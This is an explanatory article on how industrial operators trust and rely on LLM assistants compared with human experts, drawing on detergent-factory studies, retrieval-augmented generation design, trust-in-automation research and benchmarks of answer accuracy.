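# Operator trust in LLM assistants and human experts in industrial workplaces, and the design of human oversight

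## What do factory operators ask LLM assistants, and what does it mean to trust one?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a question or instruction. Manufacturers and researchers now build LLMs into chat and voice assistants for operators, the workers who run, adjust and troubleshoot production machinery. Operators ask these assistants about faults, settings and procedures, and get replies in ordinary language, usually based on the factory's own manuals and records. Without an assistant, they would ask a human expert, such as an experienced operator, a shift lead, a technician or an engineer. Because the assistant is sometimes wrong, the operator has to decide each time whether to act on its answer, perhaps while the line is stopped. That decision is the operator's part in human oversight,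 the arrangements that let people check, override or stop an AI tool and give them the time, knowledge and authority to do so.

### The work and the questions that come out of it

Much of what researchers know about operators and these assistants comes from detergent factories. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two years at two such plants in two European countries, where a team based mainly at Delft University of Technology tried out successive versions of an assistant with 40 operators, managers and technicians. Only the last two versions used an LLM, GPT-3.5. The plants ran three eight-hour shifts a day, typically with two operators to a line, and a line could switch between more than a hundred detergents as orders came in. This work is harder to reduce to routine than bulk production because,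 as the OECD's *AI in manufacturing* notes, when a factory makes different products in batches, production steps and tasks can vary significantly from one to the next.

At each switch, called a changeover, the operators reconfigure the machines and enter new settings. They then keep adjusting while the line runs, because the best speed depends on the product, the air temperature and small variations in the raw materials. Some detergents foam and need slower filling. A scale weighs each canister and stops the line if one is too light. Faults also occur, some with an error code and some without.

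Under the plants' official procedure, line operators first tried to solve a problem themselves. If they failed, they could ask more expert line operators, the shift lead or technical services for help, often by company phone. Passing a problem to someone with more expertise or authority is called escalation. Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that an assistant could become the first step of escalation, which novices would try before interrupting a colleague who is probably busy.

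In one test, the researchers gave participants tasks that a novice might bring to the assistant: to look up how to perform a prerun, to record the filling machine's current settings and to get help with a foaming filler that showed error code 33. A companion paper by an overlapping team, *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* (Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used 20 questions to compare models. An easy one was at what temperature a particular grease needs renewing, which the manual states in one place. A hard one was what to do if the central turntable is overloaded. The answer depends on several factors that the source material does not set out clearly.

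In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three staff members at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States saw an assistant's answers to six prompts about equipment use, troubleshooting, safety guidelines and machine specifications. *FactoryLLM* (2026) deals with faults that involve more than one machine. Its test case is a mobile robot that carries materials around a factory and the software that assigns the robot its missions, so a useful answer may need the documentation of both.

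Researchers wrote these examples, so they show what tool builders expect operators to ask, which may differ from what operators ask on an ordinary shift. The last round of the detergent study came closer to real use because the team had participants ask about problems they had recently faced at work, but nobody used the answers to run a production line. The industrial partner in the companion study considered a trial on a live line too risky.

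### Why companies want an assistant, and how many have one

Retirement is the reason managers give most readily. Finkel and Wurster cite a forecast in *Unlocking Tacit Knowledge in Industrial Production* that 16.5 million people in Germany will retire by 2036 while only 12.5 million enter the workforce. Many of those leaving take tacit knowledge with them, which is know-how that a skilled worker uses but has not written down or cannot easily put into words. In the detergent plants, one operator restarted a stopped line by pouring water over a canister in the filling machine, a trick that no manual contained. An operator can explain that trick in a sentence if somebody thinks to ask, but a feel for how fast a foaming product will run on a warm day is much harder to write down.

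Finkel and Wurster held two workshops in May 2025 with 23 managers from 14 German companies, most of them manufacturers. On average, the managers rated how useful LLMs would be for managing knowledge in their company at 8.2 out of 10. When they listed possible uses, they mentioned training and onboarding most often (24 times), followed by retrieving information on demand (21). But when they had a limited number of votes, they ranked retrieval first with 18 points and capturing tacit knowledge second with 17, and gave training new employees only 4. No shop-floor workers took part, so the figures reflect only managers' hopes.

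The need for an assistant was more immediate at the detergent plants. One manager told Kernan Freire and colleagues that the plant lost a few hours every week on faults that somebody had already solved, and an operator put the loss at about half an hour a day for one team on one line. Another operator said that the standard work instructions dated from 2003 or 2004 and had become "such a tangled mess". Management also wanted to shorten training, although staff disagreed on whether an assistant would do that or only make beginners independent sooner. Some staff in the companion study still preferred to ask an expert colleague when one was nearby, but a single operator ran each line at night in that plant, so there might be nobody to ask.

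The best official figures on actual AI use come from the United States, where the Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a summary of research using that survey, estimates that about 18 percent of businesses were using AI as of April 2026. Manufacturing lagged behind sectors such as information and finance, and production was among the business functions least likely to involve AI. Large employers use AI more. The working paper behind the summary, also titled *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), gives a rate of 32 percent when firms are weighted by workforce, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 37 percent for firms with at least 250 employees.

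These numbers need some care because only about a tenth of the businesses approached answered the supplementary questions on AI. Older and newer rates are also not directly comparable, because in November 2025 the bureau widened its main question from AI "in producing goods or services" to AI in any business function. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an earlier, compulsory survey of about 28,500 American manufacturing establishments, which found that 22.8 percent used some kind of AI in 2021. That survey counted plants rather than businesses and predates the current chat assistants. According to the European Data Portal, the share of EU enterprises using AI across all activities rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20.0 percent in 2025. The OECD calls uptake in EU manufacturing modest and highly fragmented, with pharmaceuticals and electronics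 ahead of food, textiles and basic metals.

None of these surveys counts LLM assistants on the shop floor. A manufacturer that uses a chatbot only for sales letters still counts as an AI user, so the share of factories where operators can ask an LLM assistant about their equipment is presumably well below the reported rates of AI use.

### From manual to answer

A general-purpose model has plenty of information about grease and turntables but none about a particular factory's filling line. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a document store and gives them to the model with the question, so that the model bases its answer on them. Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues built such a system for a detergent factory, and the turntable question illustrates how it works.

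The assistant drew on a knowledge base of documents from two sources. Management supplied manuals and procedures as PDF, Word and CSV files. Operators added reports on faults they had solved, using a form that repeats the question "why?" until they reach a root cause, and an expert operator checked each report before it was added. Errors can enter the knowledge base before any AI is involved. For example, a work instruction from 2003 may describe a turntable that the plant has since modified, or two reports may recommend different fixes. The best remedy may never have been written down, and managers at the plants complained that staff documented problems poorly in the existing reporting system.

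The software next cuts the documents into chunks of about 400 tokens (words or fragments of words), which is roughly 300 English words. Without this step, long manuals would exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, or waste computing power. A cut can separate steps or warnings that belong together. If the turntable procedure has six steps, a chunk might end after the fourth, or the warning to isolate the power might be in the previous chunk, yet each chunk would still read like a complete instruction.

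A second, smaller model turns every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that acts as coordinates for its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. When the operator asks about the overloaded turntable, the same model turns the question into a vector too, and the software looks for the chunks that lie nearest. A common measure of nearness between a question vector q and a chunk vector d is the cosine of the angle between them:

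cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software keeps the K highest-scoring chunks, where K is chosen by the designers.

This search handles different wordings of the same problem far better than a keyword search does, which matters because operators describe faults in many ways. But a passage can be close in meaning to the question and still be irrelevant to the machine, so instructions for a similar turntable on another line may score higher than the right ones. The model may also represent error codes 33 and 38 almost identically, although they call for different repairs. One operator in the two-year study called codes the most important clue for matching a fault to its solution. The search returns K chunks even if none of them is useful, and it may leave out the right chunk because it ranked K + 1. It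 can also fail if the operator doesn't say which product is running or if factory noise garbles the speech recognition.

The software then pastes the chunks into a prompt, a block of text with instructions for the model. In the detergent factory, the prompt also contained the operator's question, a description of the model as an assistant to production-line operators, and an instruction not to respond if the chunks lacked the relevant information. The system ran this process separately for manuals and issue reports, so that an operator could tell an official procedure from a colleague's fix.

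A model may not follow the instruction to stay silent, and may instead give a plausible answer based on its general training. Such an answer is a hallucination, a fluent statement that the model's sources do not support. The model can also leave out one of five steps, or decline to answer even though the passage it was given contains the answer. How often each failure happens depends on the model and the task.

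Hallucination is only part of the problem. In the companion study, Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as factual if it agreed with the passages supplied, so an assistant that faithfully repeated an outdated instruction would be scored as factual. The operator at the turntable needs an answer that is right about the machine, which requires a correct document, a search that finds it and a model that reports it properly. If each of these held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the operator would get a correct answer about 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The figures are invented, but because the probabilities multiply, a better model alone cannot make the tool reliable.

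The detergent system displayed the retrieved passages beneath its answer. An operator who reads them can spot claims they do not support. Reading them is less helpful for catching errors that come from an outdated manual, and it does not reveal whether the search missed a better passage.

Some engineers respond by giving the LLM less to do. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes part of an operator assistance system at two gas power plants, where a wrong explanation of an event's cause could lead to the wrong response. In one prototype, an LLM planned each step of its search through linked records about the plant's control logic. The engineers replaced that planning with fixed procedures and tested the change on 40 questions generated from templates. The new version used a twentieth of the tokens, cut the typical waiting time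 to a third and retrieved the same records every time a question was repeated. In the deployed design, the LLM only explains the evidence and helps classify questions that the fixed software cannot. The comparison measured token use, speed and consistency. A consistent system can still retrieve the wrong records, but engineers can find and correct a repeatable error far more easily than an intermittent one.

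### Trust, reliance and acceptance

People say they trust an assistant when they mean that they like it, use it or followed its suggestion. Lee and See (2004) separated these ideas in *Trust in automation*, a review that drew on studies of pilots, ships' crews and process operators. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, whether human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. An operator who could check everything without effort, or who had nothing to lose, would not need trust.

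Reliance is a behaviour, which for an operator with an LLM assistant means acting on its answer. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so it influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust the assistant but ignore it because typing a question takes longer than trying the usual fix. Another may have little faith in it but follow its answer anyway because the line is down at three in the morning and there is nobody to call. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

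Acceptance is a looser term. Research on new technology often uses it to mean a workforce's willingness to use a tool at all, but accepting a single answer means judging it good enough to act on. Operators can accept an assistant as a tool while rejecting many of its answers, for example if they consult it every day but discard half of what it tells them.

Accepting an answer is good only if the answer is correct. Lee and See call unwarranted reliance on automation misuse, and rejection of automation that would have helped disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers. Applied to an assistant that answers questions, the same idea gives four cases.

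| | Operator accepts the answer and acts on it | Operator rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance (a justified rejection) |

Appropriate reliance means acting on correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, the two cells on the table's diagonal. The table is a simplification, as Lee and See acknowledge about their own two categories, because reliance comes in degrees. For example, an operator may follow the first two steps of a procedure, see that the machine does not react as described, and stop.

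Two hypothetical operators, Anna and Ben, each rate their trust in the assistant at 4 out of 5. Over a week, both receive the same 20 answers, 16 right and 4 wrong, and each acts on 16 of the 20.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 15 | 12 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 3 | 0 |
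| Appropriate decisions out of 20 | 18 | 12 |

A questionnaire would show no difference between Anna and Ben, and neither would a log of how often each followed the assistant's advice. Yet Anna decided correctly in 90 percent of cases and Ben in 60 percent. Ben acted on all four wrong answers, and Anna acted on one. Anna might open the source passages and compare them with the machine, while Ben might go by how sure the answer sounds and reject correct advice that departs from habit. Because the assistant is usually right, someone who accepted all 20 answers without reading them would have decided correctly 16 times and done better than Ben. A single score can therefore make blind acceptance look good, so a careful study reports separately how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

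Lee and See's terms for trust describe what Ben lacks. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. It has good resolution when it changes as that capability changes, for instance after an update. It is specific when it applies to particular functions and moments instead of the whole system. An operator with specific trust might accept the assistant's answer on the grease temperature, which the manual states outright, but inspect the turntable before believing a diagnosis. A single rating out of five cannot show that the operator trusts these two kinds of answer differently.

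Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust in automation: how it has performed so far, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. A long run of good answers gives an operator only the first kind. An operator who also knows that the assistant searches old manuals has reason to question its answers about a machine that the plant rebuilt last spring, even if every earlier answer was correct.

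To fill in a table like Anna and Ben's, somebody has to know which answers were right. Researchers can arrange that by planting errors or having experts mark the answers. On a working production line, people may find out late or never, since a machine can restart for reasons unrelated to the advice. The two kinds of error also differ in severity. Rejecting a correct answer usually wastes time, while acting on a wrong one in a plant that handles chemicals can injure somebody.

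## Do operators prefer a human expert to an LLM assistant, and why?

Some operators prefer a human expert, at least when one is nearby, but the published evidence for this consists of a few remarks. *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* states the preference most clearly. Its abstract reports "a preference for learning from a human expert" when one is available, and a heading in its discussion describes the tool as "beneficial but inferior to human experts".

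### One remark about a nearby colleague

Both statements rest on a test with nine people aged 30 to 59 at a detergent factory, four of them managers and five operators. In four tasks, they asked the assistant several questions about a production problem or a standard procedure, filled in a report on a recent fault, had the assistant check the report's logic, and uploaded new documents. Only the first task resembles asking a colleague for help. The participants gave feedback after each task and then answered open questions about the system's benefits, its risks and what might stop people from adopting it.

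The researchers sorted the answers into six themes: usability, access to information, efficiency, adoption, safety, and "traditional vs. novel". Much of the feedback was positive. One manager liked having information at hand, and another found the replies quick. An operator wrote that the system worked well, but complained that questions had to be too specific to get a reliable answer.

The preference for people comes under the sixth theme, which quotes two operators. One wrote, "It's faster and easier to ask an expert colleague working near me". The other thought that operators might benefit more from "traditional information retrieval systems", which sounds like a searchable archive rather than a person. *LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators* (Kernan Freire, 2025), a dissertation that retells the study, adds another remark by the second operator: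 "If it is updated and specific, it can help me". The researchers therefore quote only one of the five operators as preferring a colleague. That operator was writing about speed and ease, but the abstract describes a preference about learning.

The open questions, as the researchers describe them, did not ask participants to choose between the assistant and a colleague. An unprompted remark therefore deserves some weight, but the other participants' silence does not show which they would have chosen.

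One manager also warned that "if the responses are not adequate, you risk safety". This is a good reason to check the assistant's answers in a plant that handles chemicals, but it doesn't compare the assistant with human experts. Experts give wrong advice too, and the study has no record of how often.

No human expert answered questions during the test, so the researchers could not compare the assistant's answers or response times with a human's. Participants compared the assistant with their memory of asking colleagues. They were also not dealing with a stopped production line, because the company considered a live trial too risky. Time pressure could shift the comparison in either direction, because both typing a question and waiting for a colleague to walk over would feel slower.

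### The same nine people in a larger study

The Delft group's two-year study at first seems to provide independent support. Kernan Freire and colleagues analysed 251 comments collected from two detergent factories in four phases, each with a different assistant.

| Phase | Assistant | Participants | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A researcher imitating an assistant over a headset, at the production line | Six operators, with two managers and a technician watching part of the test | 18 |
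| 2 | A text chatbot without an LLM, using data from a simulated line | 11 operators and managers in three groups | 55 |
| 3 | A voice and text assistant connected to the real line, with GPT-3.5 answering some questions | Five operators and three managers | 60 |
| 4 | An assistant that ran entirely on GPT-3.5 and drew on manuals and fault reports | Four people at the first factory and nine at the second | 118 |

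Of the 251 comments, 73 come from the two phases without an LLM. In the first phase, operators told the simulated assistant how they had solved a fault, and did not ask it for advice. The third phase is a mixed source because people also commented on production graphs, recommended machine speeds and the voice interface. The 118 comments from the last phase are the most relevant, but they come from a small group of people. Each test in the last two phases took between 15 and 30 minutes.

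The nine people at the second factory are almost certainly the nine from the shorter paper. Both groups have four managers and five operators, and both have three women and six men. Both papers quote the manager's sentence about safety, a comment on "greater speed in carrying out some small tasks" and the remark about traditional retrieval systems. The participant numbers also follow the same order, with comments from participants 1, 3 and 9 in the shorter paper attributed to participants 27, 29 and 40 in the longer one. The two papers therefore count as one source on what these people thought.

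The longer paper adds that the nine people filled in an online survey with no researcher present, so nobody could ask the operator who wrote about a nearby colleague what kind of problem they had in mind. The assistant ran on a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The study involved fewer people than its total of 40 participants suggests, because six entries in the participant list are people who had already taken part in an earlier phase.

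The longer paper offers little more about this preference. The manager who raised the safety risk also worried that the assistant might provide information less quickly, effectively and comprehensively than expert staff on site. Kernan Freire and colleagues write in their discussion that several operators preferred learning from human operators, but they give no number or quotation.

The group's earlier work did not compare the assistant with a colleague either. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Cognitive Assistants in Factories* (Kernan Freire, Foosherian and colleagues, 2023), five representatives of a detergent factory and a textile factory put their own questions to a GPT-3.5 assistant and judged the answers. The team then showed it to 22 people, including developers and researchers, and discussed its advantages and drawbacks. The factory representatives were impressed by its accuracy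 and by how well it handled badly phrased questions. But they had all used older chatbots, which are easier to outperform than an experienced colleague.

Before that, the group built CLAICA, an assistant without an LLM. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating CLAICA* (Kernan Freire, Niforatos and colleagues, 2023) reports a test with 83 people, of whom only 12 worked in a factory and the rest were students and researchers. The factory employees gave CLAICA an average usability score of 74 out of 100, against 49 from everyone else, even though they typically took longer over the tasks (503 seconds against 381). Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that the employees may have been inclined to like a tool built for them and their coworkers, or may have been comparing it with the poor software they had at work. Either explanation is a reason to discount some of the praise that factory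 staff give to a prototype.

The CLAICA team planned to follow this with a laboratory experiment comparing the assistant with the usual operator training, which uses manuals and human teachers. It would have been the first direct test of whether operators prefer a human expert to an LLM assistant, but Kernan Freire's dissertation does not include it.

### Five reasons for asking a colleague

Even if few people stated the preference, the reasons they and their co-workers gave can be examined separately. Some would apply to any assistant, however good its model, while others concern the prototype.

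The operator gave speed as the reason, which is plausible. An operator who can turn round and ask someone gets a reply as soon as they have described the fault. To use the assistant, they have to reach a computer or take out a phone, enter the question and read the answer. Poor Wi-Fi and mobile reception added to the delay in the two-year study, where operators sometimes waited 30 seconds for a response or received none.

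How much this matters depends on where the colleague is. Let *a* be the minutes an operator needs to consult the assistant and try its answer, *p* the chance that the answer solves the problem, and *h* the minutes it takes to solve the problem with a colleague's help. An operator who tries the assistant first and turns to the colleague if it fails needs a + (1 − p)h minutes on average. Going straight to the colleague takes h minutes. The assistant therefore saves time only if

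a < p × h

As an invented example, suppose that *a* is three minutes. If a colleague at the next machine can solve the problem in two, even a perfect assistant would be slower. If the colleague is busy and *h* is 20 minutes, the assistant is worth trying first as long as it solves more than 15 percent of problems. The formula leaves out the damage from wrong answers, which would raise that threshold. It also leaves out the colleague's time, which is a loss to the factory but not to the operator who interrupts. A manager may therefore want operators to try the assistant first even when they have no reason of their own to do so.

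The operator also wrote that asking a colleague was easier. This may be partly because people describe faults vaguely, and a colleague who hears "it's stuck again" can ask which machine and what the display shows. In the first phase of the two-year study, the researcher who played the assistant asked for clarification whenever an operator said "it" without naming the part. The real assistants were less dependable. Across the study, nine participants were positive about how well the assistant understood them, and eight had concerns or suggested improvements. Some of these complaints were about the chatbot without an LLM, so a current model would presumably get fewer.

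Colleagues also have the advantage of knowing the current condition of the line. One operator in the two-year study said, "We always adjust to the specific product characteristics and line conditions." A colleague on the same shift may know that the product changed an hour ago, or that the filler has been running badly since the morning. The nine people at the second factory were comparing colleagues with an assistant that had documents but no data from the machines. The version in the third phase did have live data, which a separate statistical model used to recommend speed changes, for instance when the last canister was well over the required weight. The CLAICA team listed direct access to production data as an advantage of the assistant over a human mentor, along with constant availability and never forgetting anything. Connecting an assistant to live data could therefore reduce the advantage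 colleagues have, but only for conditions that sensors record.

The same operator added that everyone has their own approach and that some people run the line more slowly. If good settings depend so much on the person and the moment, a colleague's advice may not transfer well either. However, a second operator wanted to know whether and how others had produced at higher speeds. Kernan Freire and colleagues found operators more willing to learn from others about critical faults that stop production than about fine-tuning, so an assistant that sticks to such faults avoids much of the disagreement.

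Participants in the second phase also said that mechanical problems can be hard to describe in words, that pictures might work better, and that people describe similar problems in many different ways. Older chatbots handled this variation very poorly. When the CLAICA team collected 100 spoken fault descriptions over three days, they noticed operators using "depa", "palletizer" and "depalletizer" for the same machine. Searching by meaning can handle such variation, so this part of the complaint, which was about a chatbot without an LLM, is largely out of date.

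A noise or a slight misalignment is still hard to describe. An operator can bring a colleague to the machine to look and listen, but the GPT-3.5 assistant in the last phase took only typed and spoken questions, not photographs or recordings. How often this matters depends on which faults occur. One operator thought an error code and a short description would be enough to save for later use, while another pointed out that some faults have no specific code.

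Operators may prefer human experts more because of gaps in the assistant's knowledge base than because of a general liking for people. A manager at the second factory complained about wasting time on a search when the solution was not in the system's history. Another participant in the two-year study warned that the assistant might not give good recommendations if it was "only half full of knowledge". In the 2023 trial, the detergent assistant's prompt contained about 2,000 words on some 30 faults. Kernan Freire and colleagues found that the assistant tended to give generic, unhelpful answers when the prompt had too little information on a topic.

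The two papers overlap, and if they number participants the same way, the operator who preferred a nearby colleague is participant 39 in the longer paper, who criticised some of the assistant's information as generic. This operator may have objected to the generic content rather than to asking a machine. The operator who favoured traditional retrieval systems also gave a conditional view, writing in the same survey that the system becomes useless if nobody keeps it updated.

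Gaps in an assistant's knowledge are hard to fill. Kernan Freire and colleagues observed that the line they studied for CLAICA could break down up to 30 times in an eight-hour shift, which put operators under intense time pressure and left many problems undocumented. An operator's colleagues have gaps in their knowledge too, but they can often name the person who knows the answer. An assistant can do this only if somebody has recorded who knows what.

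The last reason is that people may learn better from a person. The 2024 abstract emphasises this preference, but it has the weakest direct evidence. None of the studies by Kernan Freire and colleagues measured what a trainee learned from a human expert or an assistant. The preference does fit how the factories train people. While designing CLAICA, the team interviewed 15 staff at two detergent factories, including six machine operators, and found that novices learned almost entirely on the job from experienced operators. A human teacher can demonstrate a movement, watch the novice try it and step in before something goes wrong. The team worries that heavier use of assistants would leave fewer occasions to pass on tacit knowledge like this.

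In the interviews, experienced operators were proud of not needing instructions. They disagreed with shift leaders, who thought that even experts could benefit from suggestions, but agreed that novices could use better access to up-to-date documents. Participants in the two-year study also generally expected beginners to benefit most. But beginners are hard to recruit for such tests because a factory has few of them at any one time, so they have had little chance to say whether they would rather ask a human expert or an assistant. Novices might value a patient colleague more than experts do, or they might prefer an assistant because they could repeat a question without a colleague noticing.

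### When no expert is free

The operator was talking about a colleague "working near me", and Kernan Freire and colleagues accept that asking such a person is probably quicker and more effective if that person has the relevant knowledge. The first factory lost time on faults that somebody had already solved, which suggests that nearby colleagues often lacked that knowledge. One operator estimated the loss at half an hour a day and a manager estimated it at a few hours a week. These estimates roughly agree, since the plant ran every day.

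These figures are estimates from interviews, not measurements of downtime. They also come from a different factory than the remark about the nearby colleague, so they do not contradict it. Still, the losses should have been small if asking around worked reliably. The person who fixed a fault on Monday night may be asleep when it returns on Wednesday morning, and the operator on shift may not know that anyone has seen it before. Teams also forget their own fixes, and one operator liked being able to look up what the team had done the last time the same problem occurred. The strongest reason to use an assistant is that it can pass solutions between shifts and keep them available over time, which a nearby colleague can do only if they were there for the earlier fix.

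The researchers say they built the tool for moments when no human expert is present, or when the expert doesn't know or remember the solution. They give the example of night shifts at the second factory, where each line has one operator. But nobody observed an operator using the assistant alone at night, or asked the nine participants what they would do in that situation.

If no colleague is available and the line has stopped, even an operator who prefers to ask a colleague would probably consult the assistant, though this is a guess from the available evidence. In the formula above, a missing colleague makes *h* very large, so even a mediocre assistant could save time. Two of the five reasons for preferring a colleague also become much weaker, because nobody at the next machine can give a quick answer and nobody else there knows how the line has been behaving.

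But an operator working alone can also rely on their own experience, search the manuals, or use the company phone to call technical services or an expert on another line. The assistant's value would depend largely on how quickly someone answers the phone at night. The comparison between the assistant and documents also becomes more important, and there one of the five operators leaned towards the traditional systems. An assistant that searches the same incomplete documents can find what is in them faster, but it cannot supply information that nobody recorded.

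The assistant is most useful at night, but relying on it is also less safe then, because operators have the fewest ways to check its answers. During the day, they can show a doubtful answer to a colleague. The manager's warning about inadequate responses therefore applies most to the night shift, which the researchers use to justify the tool. If operators did use the assistant more at night, the lack of alternatives could explain it, even if they still preferred people.

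### A remote expert and an assistant on the same task

A factory can also make an absent expert available by video. The closest another group has come to a direct comparison is a trial by VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland, which tested both remote expert guidance and an LLM assistant. Five employees of the crane manufacturer Konecranes used an overhead crane to turn a gear wheel. In one part of the trial, they wore smart glasses that showed a remote expert what they saw, and the expert guided them in real time. In the other, an assistant built on GPT-4o guided them through the lifting plan and its safety instructions.

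In VTT's *AI as a support tool in industrial work*, the assistant first took the participant through the steps at a computer, replacing a printed document or PDF. It then guided each stage of the lift by voice and produced a report from the conversation afterwards. Participants appreciated the consistency of its information, because instructions tend to change as they pass from person to person, and this is one of the few points in the assistant's favour that concern a weakness of human help. But participants weren't always sure how to phrase their questions, some answers were too long, and typing during physical work was awkward.

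*Artificial intelligence assistants and smart glasses supporting meaningful industrial work* (2026) reports the trial's results, based on observation, interviews and questionnaires. The five workers responded well to both aids. They especially valued the glasses for live support and collaboration, and liked the assistant for its structured guidance and quick reports. The assistant's speech interface took more getting used to, and the glasses caused ergonomic and technical problems. Participants also raised concerns about the trustworthiness of information from AI, their autonomy and information security.

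The abstract does not rank the human expert and the LLM assistant or count how many workers preferred each. *Comparison of Human and AI-Driven Interview Data Analysis in Industrial Work Context* (Tammela, Aromaa and Lammi, 2026), which used the same interviews to test whether ChatGPT could analyse them as well as human researchers do, gives no such count either. Both analyses identified help for novices as a strength, factory noise as a problem for speech, and collaboration as something that made people feel less alone at work. The last finding presumably refers to the remote expert, but the published examples do not separate the expert from the assistant. Only ChatGPT's analysis found that worries about data privacy made workers less willing to ask freely. That analysis also attributed one comment about the assistant to the glasses, so its additional findings need some caution.

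Even a clear preference among the five workers would have been hard to interpret. The expert could see the gear and the crane through the glasses, while the assistant relied on what the worker told it. A worker who preferred the expert might have valued the live view rather than the human help. The task also suited the assistant, because a lift with a written plan has a known sequence of steps. An expert who can look around and change their mind would be more useful for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

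Although they studied different companies, models and tasks, VTT and the Delft group made some of the same observations. In both cases, people liked quick access to information, expected novices to benefit, sometimes struggled to phrase a question, and worried about wrong answers. The workers in Finland also said that the assistant and a human expert were good for different things. A plant with one operator per line at night could use the assistant for documented steps and a remote expert for anything unusual, although it would have to pay for someone to be on call.

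The assistant could do its share of that work only if its answers were good enough. Matias Vierimaa, who leads a research team at VTT, says that for widespread use, the information must be so reliable that even a novice could act on it without risking safety. If a lifting plan left out a step, an experienced operator might notice, but a novice working alone might not and would have nobody else to catch it.

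## Are the assistants' answers good enough to deserve trust?

LLM assistants usually answer correctly when a manual states the answer and the software finds the right passage. They are less dependable at working out why a machine has stopped or what to do about it. It is harder to say whether they deserve more trust than a human expert, because few researchers have checked how often experts get the same questions wrong.

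### Twenty questions for the models of 2023

Besides its test with nine factory staff, *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* includes a benchmark that compares seven models on 20 questions. Half the questions were about machine manuals and standard procedures, and half were about faults that operators had reported in their own words. The researchers gave the models each question together with text from these documents.

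One researcher marked all the answers. An answer earned a point for factuality if it agreed with the text and a point for completeness if it contained everything relevant. It collected a hallucination point if it read well but had no basis in the text. Small faults counted for half, for example when an answer gave four of five correct steps. A model that declined to answer got nothing for factuality or completeness, and the question dropped out of its hallucination score:

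hallucination score = 100 × hallucination points / (20 − unanswered questions)

| Model | Hallucination (lower is better) | Factuality | Completeness | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 97.5 | 95 | 69 |
| StableBeluga2 | 7.5 | 95 | 92.5 | 58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Llama 2 | 13 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 128 |
| Guanaco 65B | 65 | 55 | 39.5 | 131 |
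| Guanaco 33B | 65.6 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 190 |

GPT-4 came first on all three quality measures, but the differences at the top are small. Each question is worth five points, so GPT-4's factuality score of 97.5 reflects one slightly wrong answer, and its lead over GPT-3.5 is equivalent to one and a half answers. A second marker could easily have changed the order. GPT-4's hallucination score of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that hallucinates in 14 percent of its answers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of answering all 20 questions without hallucinating.

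All seven models are now several generations old. The researchers included the Guanaco models, which were already outdated, to show how fast open models were improving. StableBeluga2 scored 95 for factuality, and the larger Guanaco model scored 55. Models have improved a great deal since then, but these 20 questions could hardly measure that improvement because GPT-4 already had almost the maximum score.

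For *IM-Chat* (2025), a Korean project on injection moulding, experts graded GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 160 tasks, 60 of which required the model to combine tools. The more capable models tended to be more accurate, and the difference was greatest on the complex tasks.

### From looking up a fact to recommending an action

The Delft benchmark mainly tested whether a model could report a text faithfully. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), which compares 18 models across seven industrial fields, criticises existing benchmarks for showing little about how well models reason with industrial knowledge. An operator whose filling machine has stopped needs that reasoning, because the manual may list ten possible causes without indicating which one applies.

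Looking up a documented fact is the easiest of these jobs, though assistants still make errors. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support*, experts marked answers to 100 questions about a thermoformer, which heats and shapes plastic sheets, and an injection-moulding machine. On a scale from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (completely correct), plain GPT-4o averaged 4.14, and an assistant that could also search the machines' manuals averaged 4.58.

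An average rating like 4.58 doesn't show how many answers were mostly wrong, which is what an operator most needs to know. Over 100 answers, it could mean 58 perfect ones and 42 with a minor flaw (rated 4), or 86 perfect ones and 14 that are mostly wrong (rated 2). At least one answer was mostly wrong. When the researchers asked what the button labelled MCF OVERRIDE does, the assistant replied that it temporarily bypasses the limits on mould-closing force. The button actually moves a part called the car away from the forming station during setup. The experts also noted several critical errors by plain GPT-4o on safety-related settings, and fewer by the assistant with the manuals.

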